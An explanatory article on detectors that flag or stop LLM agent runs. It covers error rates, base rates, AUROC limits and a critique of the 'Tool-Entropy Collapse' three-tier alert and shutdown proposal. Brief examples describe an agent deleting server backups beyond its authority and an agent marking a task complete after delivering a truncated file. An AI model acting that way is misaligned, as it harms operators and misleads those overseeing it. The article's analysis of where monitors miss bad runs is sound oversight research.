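# Stopping LLM agents automatically: detector recall, false positives, and the three-tier design of alerts and shutdown

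## What does a termination detector do, and how are its errors measured?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a shell command or a web search. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. One attempt at a task is a *run*, also called a trajectory or episode in papers. A run normally ends when the model submits an answer or declares the task finished. But a run may never reach that point, the answer may be wrong, or the model may take steps the operator would not have approved.

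A *termination detector* is a program that scores a run and raises an alarm when the score is bad enough. The alarm can be logged, sent to a person who decides whether to stop the run, or used to end the run directly, and one 2026 proposal assigns separate error rates to each use. A detector tuned to catch more bad runs usually stops more good ones too.

### Fixed caps as the baseline

Most agent software already offers a cruder stopping rule, a cap on steps, time or money. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) gives limits of 40 iterations for the coding agent RepairAgent and 100 for OpenHands. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), one harness allowed 120 commands, $5 and 2,400 seconds per turn. It also showed the agent how many commands it had used, because agents without that count tended to use up the whole budget exploring and submit nothing.

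A cap takes little compute and is predictable, and running an agent without one is risky. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 places where model or tool calls could repeat with no effective bound. But a cap depends only on how much a run has consumed, which is a poor guide to the run's quality.

A tight cap on run length can stop runs that would have succeeded. In *EET*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested such a cap on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects with hidden tests that decide whether a fix works. They capped runs at the 25th percentile of the lengths seen on a related task set, with one extension to the median. Spending fell by 41.4% on average, and the share of solved tasks fell by 10.7 percentage points. Their own method asks the agent, after each code edit or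 test, how confident it is that the fix suffices, and stops work on the fix when that confidence exceeds a threshold. It cut spending by 31.8% on average and lowered the share of solved tasks by at most 0.2 points. The two averages cover different sets of agents because the cap could not be applied to one of the three. On the four configurations where both methods apply, the confidence method saved about 26%. Because this method stops when the fix looks complete, not when the run looks hopeless, the comparison shows the harm a tight cap can do but provides little evidence about detecting failure.

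Caps also miss bad runs that are short. In *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control a simulated robot, only 8.6% of the failed runs with a recorded end had used up their budget. The others submitted an answer or stopped early. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes a run in which a tool cut off the input file and printed a truncation warning. The agent delivered a partial file with 49 answers and marked the task complete after using about 1% of its 5-million-token budget.

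The proportion of failures that hit a limit varies with the model and the harness. *SWE-smith* (2025) found that one small model hit a cost or step limit on more than half of its unsolved tasks. In *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), most failures ended at a harness limit, but the limit itself caused some of them, so hitting a limit is weak evidence that a run would have failed anyway. In six configurations that often ran out of output tokens, showing the model more tools lowered success by 43.7 points, and raising the output-token cap sixteenfold shrank the loss to 2.7 points.

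Run length can also mislead because hard tasks make all runs longer. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when runs were compared within the same task, on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones. Better agents may take more steps, so this reversal does not prove that persistence helps. Still, a cap on run length will stop runs most often on difficult tasks, including runs that were about to solve them.

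### Stuck, failing or harmful

"Bad run" can mean that the agent is stuck, that it will fail its task, or that it is doing something harmful or unauthorised. A detector built for one of these can be useless for another.

Being stuck is the easiest to define, because the evidence is in the record of the run itself. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as a repeat if the agent makes a tool call it has made before, with identical arguments, and receives the same observation. Writing $a_t$ for the call at step $t$, $o_t$ for what came back and $\kappa$ for a function that removes formatting differences, step $t$ is a repeat when

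$$(\kappa(a_t), o_t) = (\kappa(a_j), o_j) \quad \text{for some } j < t.$$

A single repeat is enough to classify a run as looping. This rule is exact but much too sensitive to justify stopping a run, because it would flag an agent that checks twice whether a slow job has finished. It also misses an agent that varies its commands without making progress. The checker in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) covers slightly more cases, with rules for repeated failing commands, recurring errors and rereading without an edit. When these patterns appear, the harness intervenes and the run continues.

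Predicting failure means predicting how a run will end, and many failing runs never look stuck. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) traced 47 failed coding runs, estimating the chance of success from successive points in each. The decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through. In seven of the runs, no explicit sign of failure appeared after the first edit, and the agent usually submitted a patch that did not work. The tasks were chosen because the agent solved them between a quarter and three quarters of the time, so no detector could have perfectly separated failing runs from successful ones at the first step.

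Training data for failure predictors has a related weakness. *StopLoss* (2026) trains its monitor on short windows of a run, each containing the step count and the last three actions with their results. It labels every window from a failed run "abort". In use, the monitor stops a run when its abort score crosses a calibrated threshold. But *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which examined 1,000 runs step by step, found correct and incorrect steps in both successful and failed runs. Some windows labelled "abort" must therefore show sound work.

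Harm is separate from both looping and failure. Suppose an operator asks an agent to free disk space on a server, and the agent deletes the backups. The run is short, repeats nothing and achieves its goal, so a loop detector and a failure predictor would both correctly raise no alert. The nearest older problem is computer intrusion detection. Stefan Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), includes insiders who abuse legitimate privileges among the intruders to be detected, and an agent with valid credentials is in much the same position. He describes two detection strategies. One looks for patterns specified in advance, and misses new kinds of abuse. The other flags whatever is unusual, including legitimate behaviour. With either strategy, someone has to decide what the agent was allowed to do, which can't be determined from the task's outcome.

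### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Suppose an operator has 100 finished runs and knows that 10 were bad. A detector gives each run a *score* between 0 and 1, where higher means more suspicious, and fires on every run that scores at or above a *threshold*. The figures below are invented.

| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs on which it fires (of 10) | 5 | 9 |
| Good runs on which it fires (of 90) | 2 | 18 |
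| Recall | 5/10 = 50% | 9/10 = 90% |
| False-positive rate | 2/90 = 2.2% | 18/90 = 20% |
| Precision | 5/7 = 71% | 9/27 = 33% |

*Recall* is the share of bad runs on which the detector fires. The *false-positive rate* is the share of good runs on which it fires. *Precision* is the share of alarms raised on bad runs, and the *base rate* is the share of all runs that are bad, here 10%. Each threshold gives a recall and a false-positive rate, and this pair is called an *operating point*. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 makes the detector fire on four more bad runs and sixteen more good ones.

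Detectors often have more than one adjustable setting. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), a monitor votes after each step and aborts the run once the votes reach a set total or a set number occur in a row. The designers searched over these settings for the highest recall that kept the false-positive rate within a set limit, and they measured both rates per run. The unit matters because a monitor that scores every step has many chances to raise a false alarm, so a small false-positive rate per step can become a large one per run.

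The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Its ends are fixed, because a detector that never fires has both rates at 0% and one that always fires has both at 100% (Axelsson, 1999, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*). The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random bad run scores higher than a random good one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, while 1 means that every bad run scores higher than every good one.

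The example has 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of a bad run and a good run. If we know only the two thresholds and count runs between the same thresholds as ties, the bad runs get credit for 801 of the 900 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. The same detector misses half the bad runs when false alarms must stay near 2%. AUROC averages over the whole curve, including false-positive rates of 40% or 70% that no operator would accept for automatic stopping, so two detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely at low false-positive rates.

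AUROC also depends on which runs are compared. A detector can get a high AUROC by recognising difficult tasks, since most runs on those tasks fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore examines how well a monitor still separates good runs from bad ones when it compares only runs by the same model on the same task.

### When bad runs are rare

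Recall and the false-positive rate each look at one group of runs, so neither depends directly on how common bad runs are. Precision does:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{recall} \times \text{base rate} + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

The numerator is the share of all runs that are bad and set off the alarm. The denominator adds the good runs that set it off too. Holding the two operating points of the example fixed and changing only the base rate gives these values:

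| Base rate | Precision at threshold 0.8 | Precision at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 33% |
| 1% | 19% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.4% |

In the bottom row of the table, 10 of the 10,000 runs are bad. The strict threshold catches 5 of them and also fires on 222 good runs.

Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection uses the same calculation with less favorable numbers. He imagined a small computer installation that writes a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. Even with perfect recall, a false-positive rate of 0.001% makes only 66% of alarms genuine. At a rate of 0.1%, which would look excellent on most test sets, only about 2% are genuine. Recall matters much less. Lowering it from 100% to 70% at the 0.001% rate reduces precision only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson expected the security officer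 to learn to ignore a system with so many false alarms. He based this on studies of industrial plant operators and conceded that nobody had tested it for intrusion alarms.

His installation was hypothetical, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector. For at least half of a detector's alarms to be correct, its false-positive rate can be no higher than its recall times the odds of a bad run. With 90% recall and one bad run in a thousand, the highest acceptable false-positive rate is about 0.09%.

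How much this applies to agents depends on what the detector is meant to catch. Task failure is seldom rare. The 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied failed between 21% and 85% of their tasks. At those base rates, the loose threshold in the example would have a precision of 54% to 96% if its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same. Harmful runs should be far rarer in ordinary service, so Axelsson's problem fully applies to them. Precision measured on a test set in which half the runs are bad is not a reliable estimate of precision in either case.

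### Which runs count as good

All of these measures depend on how someone has sorted the runs into bad and good, and the sorting can change the result more than the detector does. In another invented set of 100 runs, 10 get stuck in a loop and fail, 30 fail in some other way, and 60 succeed. A loop detector fires on 8 of the looping runs, 12 of the other failures and 3 of the successes. If every run that didn't loop counts as good, the false-positive rate is 15 out of 90, or 17%. If only successful runs count as good, it is 3 out of 60, or 5%. Precision rises from 8 out of 23 to 20 out of 23 if an alarm on any failed run counts as correct.

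The 5% figure is more relevant for a detector that ends runs to save money, because stopping a run that was going to fail anyway loses little. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* defines its false-positive rate this way, as the share of successful runs wrongly aborted. If the detector is supposed to tell an engineer what went wrong, the 12 misdiagnosed failures are real errors, and the 17% figure is the fair one.

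*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* defines "successful" by the standard used in each agent's original evaluation. For OpenHands, a patch has to pass the benchmark's tests. For RepairAgent, it also has to be semantically equivalent to the developer's fix, as judged by manual inspection. If a run produces a wrong patch that passes the tests, an alarm on that run counts as a false positive under the OpenHands standard but as a correct detection under RepairAgent's.

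When a detector is meant to catch harm, the denominator of its false-positive rate must be all runs that stayed within their authority, including those that failed. If the denominator were successful runs instead, an alarm on the agent that deleted the backups would count as a false positive, because the run did what the operator had asked.

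## What did the three-tier proposal measure?

The proposal to give each use of an alarm its own error rates comes from one small study, *Tool-Entropy Collapse* (Vicentino, 2026). Caio Vicentino, who works independently under the name OpenInterpretability, analysed 99 runs by Alibaba's language model Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of coding tasks from real software projects. Forty runs succeeded and 59 failed. He published the working paper in May 2026 on Zenodo, which does not peer-review what it hosts. Moderators of the forum LessWrong rejected his post about the study under their rules on LLM-assisted writing and on quality. The published figures are detailed enough for readers to check much of the study with arithmetic.

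### Runs that look finished and never end

Vicentino started with a linear *probe*, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of features from a model's internal activations. It used activations from layer 43 of 64, taken just before a tool call, and the ten features whose averages differed most between successful and failed runs. He tested it by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data, scoring the remaining fifth, and repeating until every run had a score. The AUROC was 0.934.

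However, the probe indicated success in 20 of the 59 failures. Its score stayed above 0.70, and the median final score was 1.000. In 19 of these 20 runs, the agent had written a patch, but it never called `finish_tool`, the command that declares the task complete, and kept working until its budget ran out. Vicentino calls this *wandering*. It accounts for 34% of the failures, and Vicentino's summary of the results gives a 95% interval of 22% to 46%.

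*The Lever Is Late* (2026), a later OpenInterpretability paper on the same runs, estimated how likely the model was to call the finish tool at the point of decision. The probability was 0.59 in successful runs and 0.07 in wandering ones. Forcing the value of an internal feature that tracks "done" changed the probability by −0.001. On this evidence, from one model and one family of tasks, the internal state that the probe reads has little effect on whether the agent stops.

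The probe's high AUROC is hard to square with a blind spot of this size. If 0.934 compares the 40 successes with all 59 failures, it is a weighted average of the AUROC on the 20 wandering runs, $A_w$, and the AUROC on the other 39 failures. Suppose the probe separates those 39 from the successes perfectly. Then

$$\frac{20\,A_w + 39 \times 1}{59} = 0.934, \qquad A_w \approx 0.81.$$

If it separates them less than perfectly, $A_w$ must be higher. So the probe must rank a success above a wandering run in at least four pairs out of five. It misses the wandering runs at a cutoff of 0.70, which is the cutoff Vicentino used to pick them out. A higher cutoff might catch some of them, although a median final score of 1.000 leaves little room to raise it. The two figures may also rest on different scores, such as the average over the run for one and the last turn for the other.

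How often agents fail to finish depends heavily on the model. In *Reference Tables*, an analysis of SWE-bench Pro runs by the software company nilenso, Claude Sonnet 4.5 submitted nothing in 12 of 730 runs (1.6%) and GPT-5 in 107 of 730 (15%). Wandering runs alone made up 20% of Vicentino's Qwen sample.

### Tool-use entropy

The signal that gives the paper its title measures how evenly an agent spreads its calls over its tools. Take a stretch of a run with $N$ tool calls, $n_k$ of them to tool $k$, and let $p_k = n_k/N$. The standard (Shannon) entropy is

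$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

It is 0 when every call goes to the same tool and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 K$ bits, when the agent uses $K$ tools equally often.

Suppose an agent makes ten calls in this order: search, view, edit, test, view, search, edit, test, view, edit. The shares are 0.2 for search, 0.3 for view, 0.3 for edit and 0.2 for test, so

$$H = -(2 \times 0.2 \log_2 0.2 + 2 \times 0.3 \log_2 0.3) \approx 1.97 \text{ bits}.$$

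A second agent runs the tests nine times and views a file once, so its shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and its entropy is about 0.47 bits. A third alternates between testing and viewing, five times each, and has an entropy of exactly 1 bit.

The third agent matches Vicentino's description of wandering, in which the agent cycles through test, view, test, view. But his detector fires when entropy falls *below* a threshold, and the two stricter thresholds he gives are 0.45 and 0.40. If entropy is measured in bits over the two tool names, an even alternation has an entropy of 1 and would never trigger the detector at those thresholds. Entropy drops below 0.45 only when one tool accounts for more than nine in ten calls.

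The gap may come from the harness. If the harness sends both test commands and file views through one shell tool, a log of tool names records them as the same tool, and the entropy of a run that alternates between them falls to 0. The threshold therefore depends on how the harness names its calls, and a team that copies 0.45 into a different harness has no reason to expect the same error rates.

Entropy also ignores order. An agent that repeats the sequence search, view, edit, test ten times has the maximum entropy for four tools, even if it is stuck. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026), which proposes similar measures for monitoring, notes that low entropy may reflect appropriate specialisation. A task that needs thirty test runs and little else will look like a collapse even if the agent is working well.

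Some papers use "tool entropy" for a different quantity. In *EGSS* (2026), a method for coding agents, it measures the model's uncertainty about which tool to choose at a single step. That uncertainty can be low at every step even when the run uses many tools, so a threshold set for one measure does not apply to the other.

The version based on counts is attractive in practice because it needs very little data. *tau bench tool distribution drift*, a separate project that scores agents by tool entropy, reads only the name of each tool, so arguments and prompts can stay on the machine where the agent runs. It doesn't need access to the model's activations either.

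### The six detectors

Vicentino tried six detector designs. Three read the agent's text, two read its activations, and one read its tool calls. Vicentino's post reports the results as percentages, which correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 20 wandering runs and 40 successful ones.

| Detector | Wandering runs caught (of 20) | Successful runs flagged (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Text, after the run | 7 (35%) | 0 (0%) |
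| Text, early warning | 6 (30%) | 6 (15%) |
| Text, persistence | 2 (10%) | 2 (5%) |
| Cross-layer disagreement | 13 (65%) | 12 (30%) |
| Tool-entropy collapse | 11 (55%) | 2 (5%) |
| Residual stability | 3 (15%) | 2 (5%) |

The text detector that works on finished runs caught 7 of the 20 wandering runs and raised no false alarms. A text detector meant to give early warning caught about as many but also flagged six successful runs, and Vicentino judged those false alarms unacceptable.

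The persistence detector tested Vicentino's suspicion that wandering agents were stuck in a loop of checking their own work. He expected them to keep repeating phrases such as "tests pass" over consecutive turns. The detector caught two wandering runs but also flagged two successful ones. He reports that successful agents repeated such phrases more, the opposite of what he expected, at p = 0.92. That p-value does not establish that they did. If the test was one-sided, 0.92 in the predicted direction corresponds to about 0.08 in the other, and if it was two-sided, it gives no evidence of a difference. The safe reading is that repeated claims of completion did not identify wandering runs in this sample.

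The same loop appeared in the agents' actions. Wandering agents kept returning to the same few tools while varying their wording. The median tool-use entropy of the wandering runs was 0.41 times that of the successful ones (p = 1.0 × 10⁻⁶). A detector based on this pattern caught 11 of the 20 wandering runs and flagged two successful ones.

The two remaining designs read the residual stream, the running vector of activations that each layer of the model reads and adds to. One fires when readings from different layers disagree. It caught 13 wandering runs, more than any other single design, but also flagged 12 successful runs. The other relies on how stable the activations are. It caught three wandering runs, and Vicentino counted it as a null result for termination.

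These rates leave out the other 39 failures, because recall is calculated only on wandering runs and the false-positive rate only on successful ones. That is fairly harmless for a detector that ends runs to save money, but an operator can't calculate from the published rates what share of all alarms would be for wandering runs. On the 60 runs the rates cover, 11 of the entropy detector's 13 alarms were correct. If it also fired on 10 of the other 39 failures, only 11 of its 23 alarms would be for wandering runs.

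### Joining detectors, and the three tiers

Two of the three tiers use a pair of detectors and raise an alarm when either one fires. For detectors A and B, the recall of the pair is

$$\text{recall}_{A \text{ or } B} = \text{recall}_A + \text{recall}_B - \text{recall}_{A \text{ and } B},$$

where the last term is the share of bad runs on which both fire. The false-positive rate follows the same rule, with good runs in place of bad ones. Neither rate of the pair can be lower than the higher of the two single rates, so the rule always risks buying recall with false alarms. It works best when the detectors catch different bad runs and make their mistakes on the same good ones.

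For automatic termination, Vicentino combined the after-run text detector with the entropy detector. Alone, the text detector caught 7 wandering runs and the entropy detector caught 11. Together they caught 14, because both caught the same 4. The text detector flagged no successful runs, so the pair had only the entropy detector's two false alarms, and the three extra catches seem to have added none. For advisory alerts, he combined the text detector with the cross-layer detector, which caught 13 alone. Together they caught 16, again with 4 caught by both, and had only the cross-layer detector's 12 false alarms.

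| Tier | Use | Detectors | Recall | False-positive rate | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forensics | Analysing logs | Text, after the run | 35% | 0% | 0 |
| 2. Advisory | Alerting a person during the run | Text, or cross-layer disagreement | 80% | 30% | 15 turns |
| 3. Automatic termination | Ending the run | Text, or tool-entropy collapse | 70% | 5% | "post-hoc" |

The reasoning behind the tiers is sound. A person can dismiss a false advisory alert, so tier 2 allows six times as many false alarms as tier 3 to get higher recall and earlier warning. When termination is automatic, nobody can dismiss a false alarm before the agent is stopped. Vicentino adds that a customer should agree to an explicit false-positive budget before using automatic termination.

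The advisory tier looks weaker when its two detectors are considered separately. The text detector, which alone caught 3 of the 16 runs, works only after a run has ended, so those three cannot have come with 15 turns of warning. At most 13 of the 20 wandering runs (65%) produced an alert while someone could still respond, and 12 of the 40 successful runs produced one too. The cross-layer detector also needs the model's activations, which a company using a closed model through an API does not have. Such a company could run tiers 1 and 3 from its logs, but not tier 2.

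Vicentino also gives two stricter settings for the entropy detector, without the text detector. At a threshold of 0.45 it caught 50% of the wandering runs (10 of 20), and at 0.40 it caught 25% (5 of 20). Both settings flagged 2.5% of the successes. The 0.40 setting missed five more wandering runs without removing any false alarms, so there was no reason to choose it on these runs. Those five runs had entropies between 0.40 and 0.45, and a small change in how an agent works or in how a harness names its tools could shift all five values.

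The published counts also limit how the termination pair could perform at the 0.45 setting, where the entropy detector catches one fewer failed run. If the text detector also caught that run, the pair still catches 14 (70% recall). If not, it catches 13 (65%). Either way, the pair flags one successful run (a 2.5% false-positive rate), since the text detector flags none. On this sample, either result is at least as good a trade-off as the 70% recall and 5% false-positive rate of the pair Vicentino put in the tier. However, the false alarms differ by only one run, which is too little to base a choice on.

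### Sampling error with 60 runs

A false-positive rate of 5% here means 2 runs out of 40. The range of true rates reasonably compatible with that count, given by a 95% exact binomial interval, is 0.6% to 17%. If the true rate were 17%, a result of 2 or fewer would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.6%, a result of 2 or more would be equally rare.

| Setting | Recall | 95% interval | False-positive rate | 95% interval |
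|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 7/20 = 35% | 15–59% | 0/40 = 0% | 0–9% |
| Tier 2 | 16/20 = 80% | 56–94% | 12/40 = 30% | 17–47% |
| Tier 3 | 14/20 = 70% | 46–88% | 2/40 = 5% | 0.6–17% |
| Entropy alone, below 0.45 | 10/20 = 50% | 27–73% | 1/40 = 2.5% | 0.06–13% |
| Entropy alone, below 0.40 | 5/20 = 25% | 9–49% | 1/40 = 2.5% | 0.06–13% |

The study's data can't establish any false-positive rate precisely enough for a decision about automatic stopping. They are consistent with tier 3 stopping one good run in six or one in a hundred, and even the forensic tier's 0% is compatible with a true rate of nearly 9%. The data do support the ordering of the tiers, since 12 false alarms out of 40 is clearly more than 2.

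On the project's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, Vicentino describes the termination detector as the first of its kind with a "sub-5%" false-positive rate at high recall, and says that this makes production use viable. The counts don't support these claims, because the measured rate was 5% and the upper end of its interval is more than three times as high.

These intervals also assume that Vicentino fixed the detectors and thresholds before he looked at the runs. If he chose them by their results on the same 60 runs, the true error rates are probably higher than the measured ones. A threshold that flags exactly two of 40 successful runs depends on which runs happened to be the most repetitive, and a new sample would contain different ones. The abstract of the revised *Tool-Entropy Collapse* (2026, version 0.9) reports 70% recall and 5% false positives "on the primary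 dataset". It does not describe how he set the thresholds or mention separate runs for setting them. Choosing the best of six designs, and then the best pairs, introduces the same bias even if he fixed each threshold in advance.

Five days earlier, OpenInterpretability had published *Explore-Consolidate Dynamics in Cross-Probe Coherence Separate Successful and Failed LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), which used the same 99 runs to test whether the correlation between several probes predicts success. Its author had withdrawn claims for five single probes before reaching the main finding. A check planned in advance then showed that differences in run length explained much of an early version of the main result. The paper reports all this openly, but with so many attempts on one small dataset, some patterns will look strong by chance, and only new runs can show which ones hold.

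### What a late alarm can save

The lead time for automatic termination is "post-hoc", meaning that Vicentino measured the 70% and 5% on finished runs. By then the wandering agents had spent their budgets, so there was nothing left to terminate.

Once a run is over, a simple script that searches the log for a call to the finish tool would do better than an entropy detector. A wandering run is by definition one in which the agent never called that tool, so the script would have 100% recall and no false alarms, assuming that the successful agents did call it. An entropy detector is therefore useful only if it fires before the run ends, and the tier 3 figures do not measure whether it does.

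Both rates would probably be worse in live use. Early in a run, the detector has few calls to count. In a follow-up on the same runs, *No Better Than Behavioral* (2026), tool entropy had an AUROC of 0.888 when measured late and 0.688 when measured over the first ten turns. A successful agent may also rerun one failing test for a while before it moves on. That run can look varied when scored once at the end, over enough of its calls, but a detector that checks after every turn might stop it during the repetitive stretch.

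A post-hoc alarm can still keep an unfinished patch from reaching the next stage of a pipeline, or help an engineer sort a backlog of failed runs by cause. It could also trigger something milder than termination. In *Modality Matters* (2026), a single interrupting message at a point of entropy collapse raised the completion rate of the 20 wandering runs from 30% to 70%. These uses fit the forensic or advisory tiers better than the tier that ends runs without human approval.

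### Other models and other tasks

Vicentino also compared wandering and successful runs in three more datasets, which are public records of other agents doing coding tasks. This comparison is the best evidence that the low tool entropy found in the 60 runs was not due to chance.

| Model | Wandering / successful runs | Median entropy, wandering ÷ successful | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 20 / 40 | 0.41 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
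| Llama-70b | 1,358 / 488 | 0.41 | < 10⁻¹⁵ |
| GPT-5 router | 137 / 664 | 0.71 | 8.9 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,116 / 1,813 | not usable | not usable |

His post counts this as three confirmations out of four, but one of the three is the Qwen sample in which he found the effect, which leaves two other models that confirm it. The runs used different harnesses and models from different developers, so a quirk of one setup is unlikely to explain the effect.

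The Claude data could not test the hypothesis. The runs had been selected as training material, and successful and failed runs followed the same sequence of tools, ending in a submission, so entropy could not separate them. The failed runs were also the wrong kind of failure, because an agent that submits its work is not wandering.

The label "wandering" can't mean exactly the same thing in every row. In the Qwen runs it depended partly on a probe inside the model. Outsiders cannot read GPT-5's activations, so its label must be based on outward behaviour, presumably the missing submission. The GPT-5 comparison is therefore more relevant to an operator who has only logs, but it is a weaker test of the original claim about a probe's blind spot.

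The replications also lack what an operator most needs, which is recall and false-positive rates. Very small p-values are a poor substitute, because they shrink as samples grow. For a rank test such as the Mann–Whitney test, with $m$ wandering and $n$ successful runs, the link between the test statistic $z$ and the AUROC is roughly

$$\text{AUROC} \approx 0.5 + z\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}.$$

For the Qwen runs, p = 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ gives an AUROC of about 0.89. That agrees with the 0.888 in the follow-up and suggests that Vicentino used a test of this kind. On the same assumption, the GPT-5 result implies an AUROC of about 0.83, which is respectable but lower than Qwen's, even though the p-value is 28 orders of magnitude smaller. For Llama, the published bound implies only that the AUROC is at least about 0.62, because with 1,846 runs even a modest difference can give a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. The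 true figure may well be higher. We can't tell from these AUROCs how many wandering runs the detector would catch at a 5% false-positive rate on GPT-5 or Llama, and the threshold that works for Qwen may not work for either of them.

Vicentino found the identical ratio of 0.41 in Qwen and Llama striking, but he toned down his interpretation of it. The original abstract of *Tool-Entropy Collapse*, dated 24 May 2026, called entropy collapse "the breakthrough signal" and the three tiers "all shippable". Version 0.9, with the same date and numbers, calls it the most promising candidate among the signals tested. According to its notes, *Tool-Entropy Collapse* now calls for independent replication on more models before anyone treats the match as a discovery, and it warns about the sample of 20 and the problems false positives would cause at scale. This caution is justified because a ratio of medians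 from 20 and 40 runs is imprecise, and GPT-5's 0.71 shows that the ratio is not constant across models.

The signal disappeared outside software engineering. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has released MALT, a dataset of agent runs on more than 15 families of tasks, including word puzzles, hacking challenges and machine-learning research. Vicentino used the runs labelled as cases of the agent giving up as his wandering group. Their entropy was 1.459, against 1.449 for successful runs, a ratio of 1.007 with p = 0.81.

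One good explanation he offers is the mismatch of labels. An agent that gives up stops trying, while a wandering agent keeps working until its budget runs out, so MALT may provide little evidence about wandering either way. He also points to MALT's small set of actions, essentially running shell commands, running Python and submitting, but this explanation is less convincing. With three tools, entropy cannot exceed $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, which limits how varied a successful run can look. But a stuck agent could still call the shell repeatedly, which would drive its entropy towards 0. If the figures are in bits, the agents that gave up were using their few tools almost evenly.

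Vicentino limits his claim to long coding tasks in which the agent has many tools to choose from. The study provides no evidence that low tool entropy signals trouble in agents that answer support tickets or browse the web.

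## How much recall do other detectors keep when false alarms must be rare?

Detectors tested in 2026 caught from 5% to 72% of bad runs at false-positive rates of around 5%. The same detector can catch half of the bad runs in one setting and almost none in another. Headline figures often obscure this variation because many are AUROCs, F1 scores or results at a fixed flag rate, which give little information about the false-positive rate unless they are converted.

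### Monitors fitted to healthy runs

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) presents monitors that need no examples of failure and no second language model. At each step, the monitor turns the agent's output, the model's uncertainty about its own words, and details such as the tool used and its response time into a row of numbers. An *echo-state network*, a recurrent neural network whose internal connections are random and fixed, then predicts the next row. Only the network's final linear layer is fitted to healthy runs, which takes 1.7 seconds.

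A run that goes wrong should become harder to predict. One surprising step proves little, so the monitor adds up surprise over time with a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum):

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z(q_t) - \kappa).$$

Here $q_t$ is the prediction error at step $t$, $z$ compares it with the errors on healthy runs, and $\kappa$ is a constant that lowers the sum while errors stay ordinary. The monitor keeps a separate sum for each group of measurements and raises an alarm when the largest sum crosses a threshold.

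Dubey sets the threshold from a false-alarm budget. With a 5% budget, only 5% of healthy validation runs have a highest score above the threshold. This fixes the false-positive rate per run, however often the monitor checks. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a monitor that does learn from failed runs, also sets its threshold from the highest risk score in each calibration run.

The best-known result for Dubey's monitors is that they catch 71% of failures at a 5% false-alarm budget. According to the abstract of *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) on Hugging Face, this result comes from 2,823 agent runs. According to the body of the paper, it comes from a simulator that generates the monitor's input directly, without a language model. In the simulator, the monitor caught 70.7% of failures with 4.4% false alarms, and Dubey states that no claim about deployment rests on those data.

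Recall was lower for live agents with real tools. In most of the bad runs, Dubey had deliberately caused a fault, such as a loop or a corrupted search result. On a long research task, at the same false-alarm budget, the monitor caught 57% of the bad runs by an agent using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and 38% of those by an agent using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Gemini runs had a median of 4 steps left after the fault, compared with 8 for the Qwen runs. Among runs with similar numbers of steps left, recall was nearly equal for the two agents, at 53% and 56%.

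Recall also depends on the kind of fault. Across the sets of live runs, the monitor caught between 48% and 100% of loops but at most 20% of cases where the agent received the wrong document. A wrong document changes the information the agent works from but not necessarily how it behaves, so the monitor's measurements may stay normal.

### What AUROC leaves open

Dubey also ran the monitor on two collections of agent runs built by other researchers. These were AFTraj-2K, which has 1,111 healthy and 771 failed runs, and part of the safety benchmark ATBench. The AUROCs were similar, at 0.745 on AFTraj-2K and 0.779 on ATBench, but the monitor caught only 4.8% of the failures in AFTraj-2K, compared with 31% of the unsafe runs in ATBench. The false-alarm budget for the AFTraj-2K result was 5%, so an alarm that fired on 5% of runs at random would have caught about as many failures.

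Timing explains much of the AFTraj-2K result. Of its failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of going wrong, and the monitor caught none of these. It caught about half of the 53 failures that continued for at least nine steps. The monitor could still rank many failed runs above healthy ones, which is what AUROC measures, but few failed runs scored high enough to cross a strict threshold.

A simple bound shows how little AUROC can guarantee. Let $A$ be the AUROC and $r$ the recall at false-positive rate $f$. The ROC curve can be no higher than $r$ to the left of $f$ and no higher than 1 to the right, so $A \le rf + (1-f)$, and therefore

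$$r \ge \frac{A - 1 + f}{f}.$$

A detector with an AUROC of 0.988 must have at least 76% recall at a 5% false-positive rate. At a 1% false-positive rate, the same AUROC does not guarantee that the detector catches anything. An AUROC of 0.85 does not guarantee this even at 5%. Most detectors do better than this worst case, but their AUROC does not show by how much.

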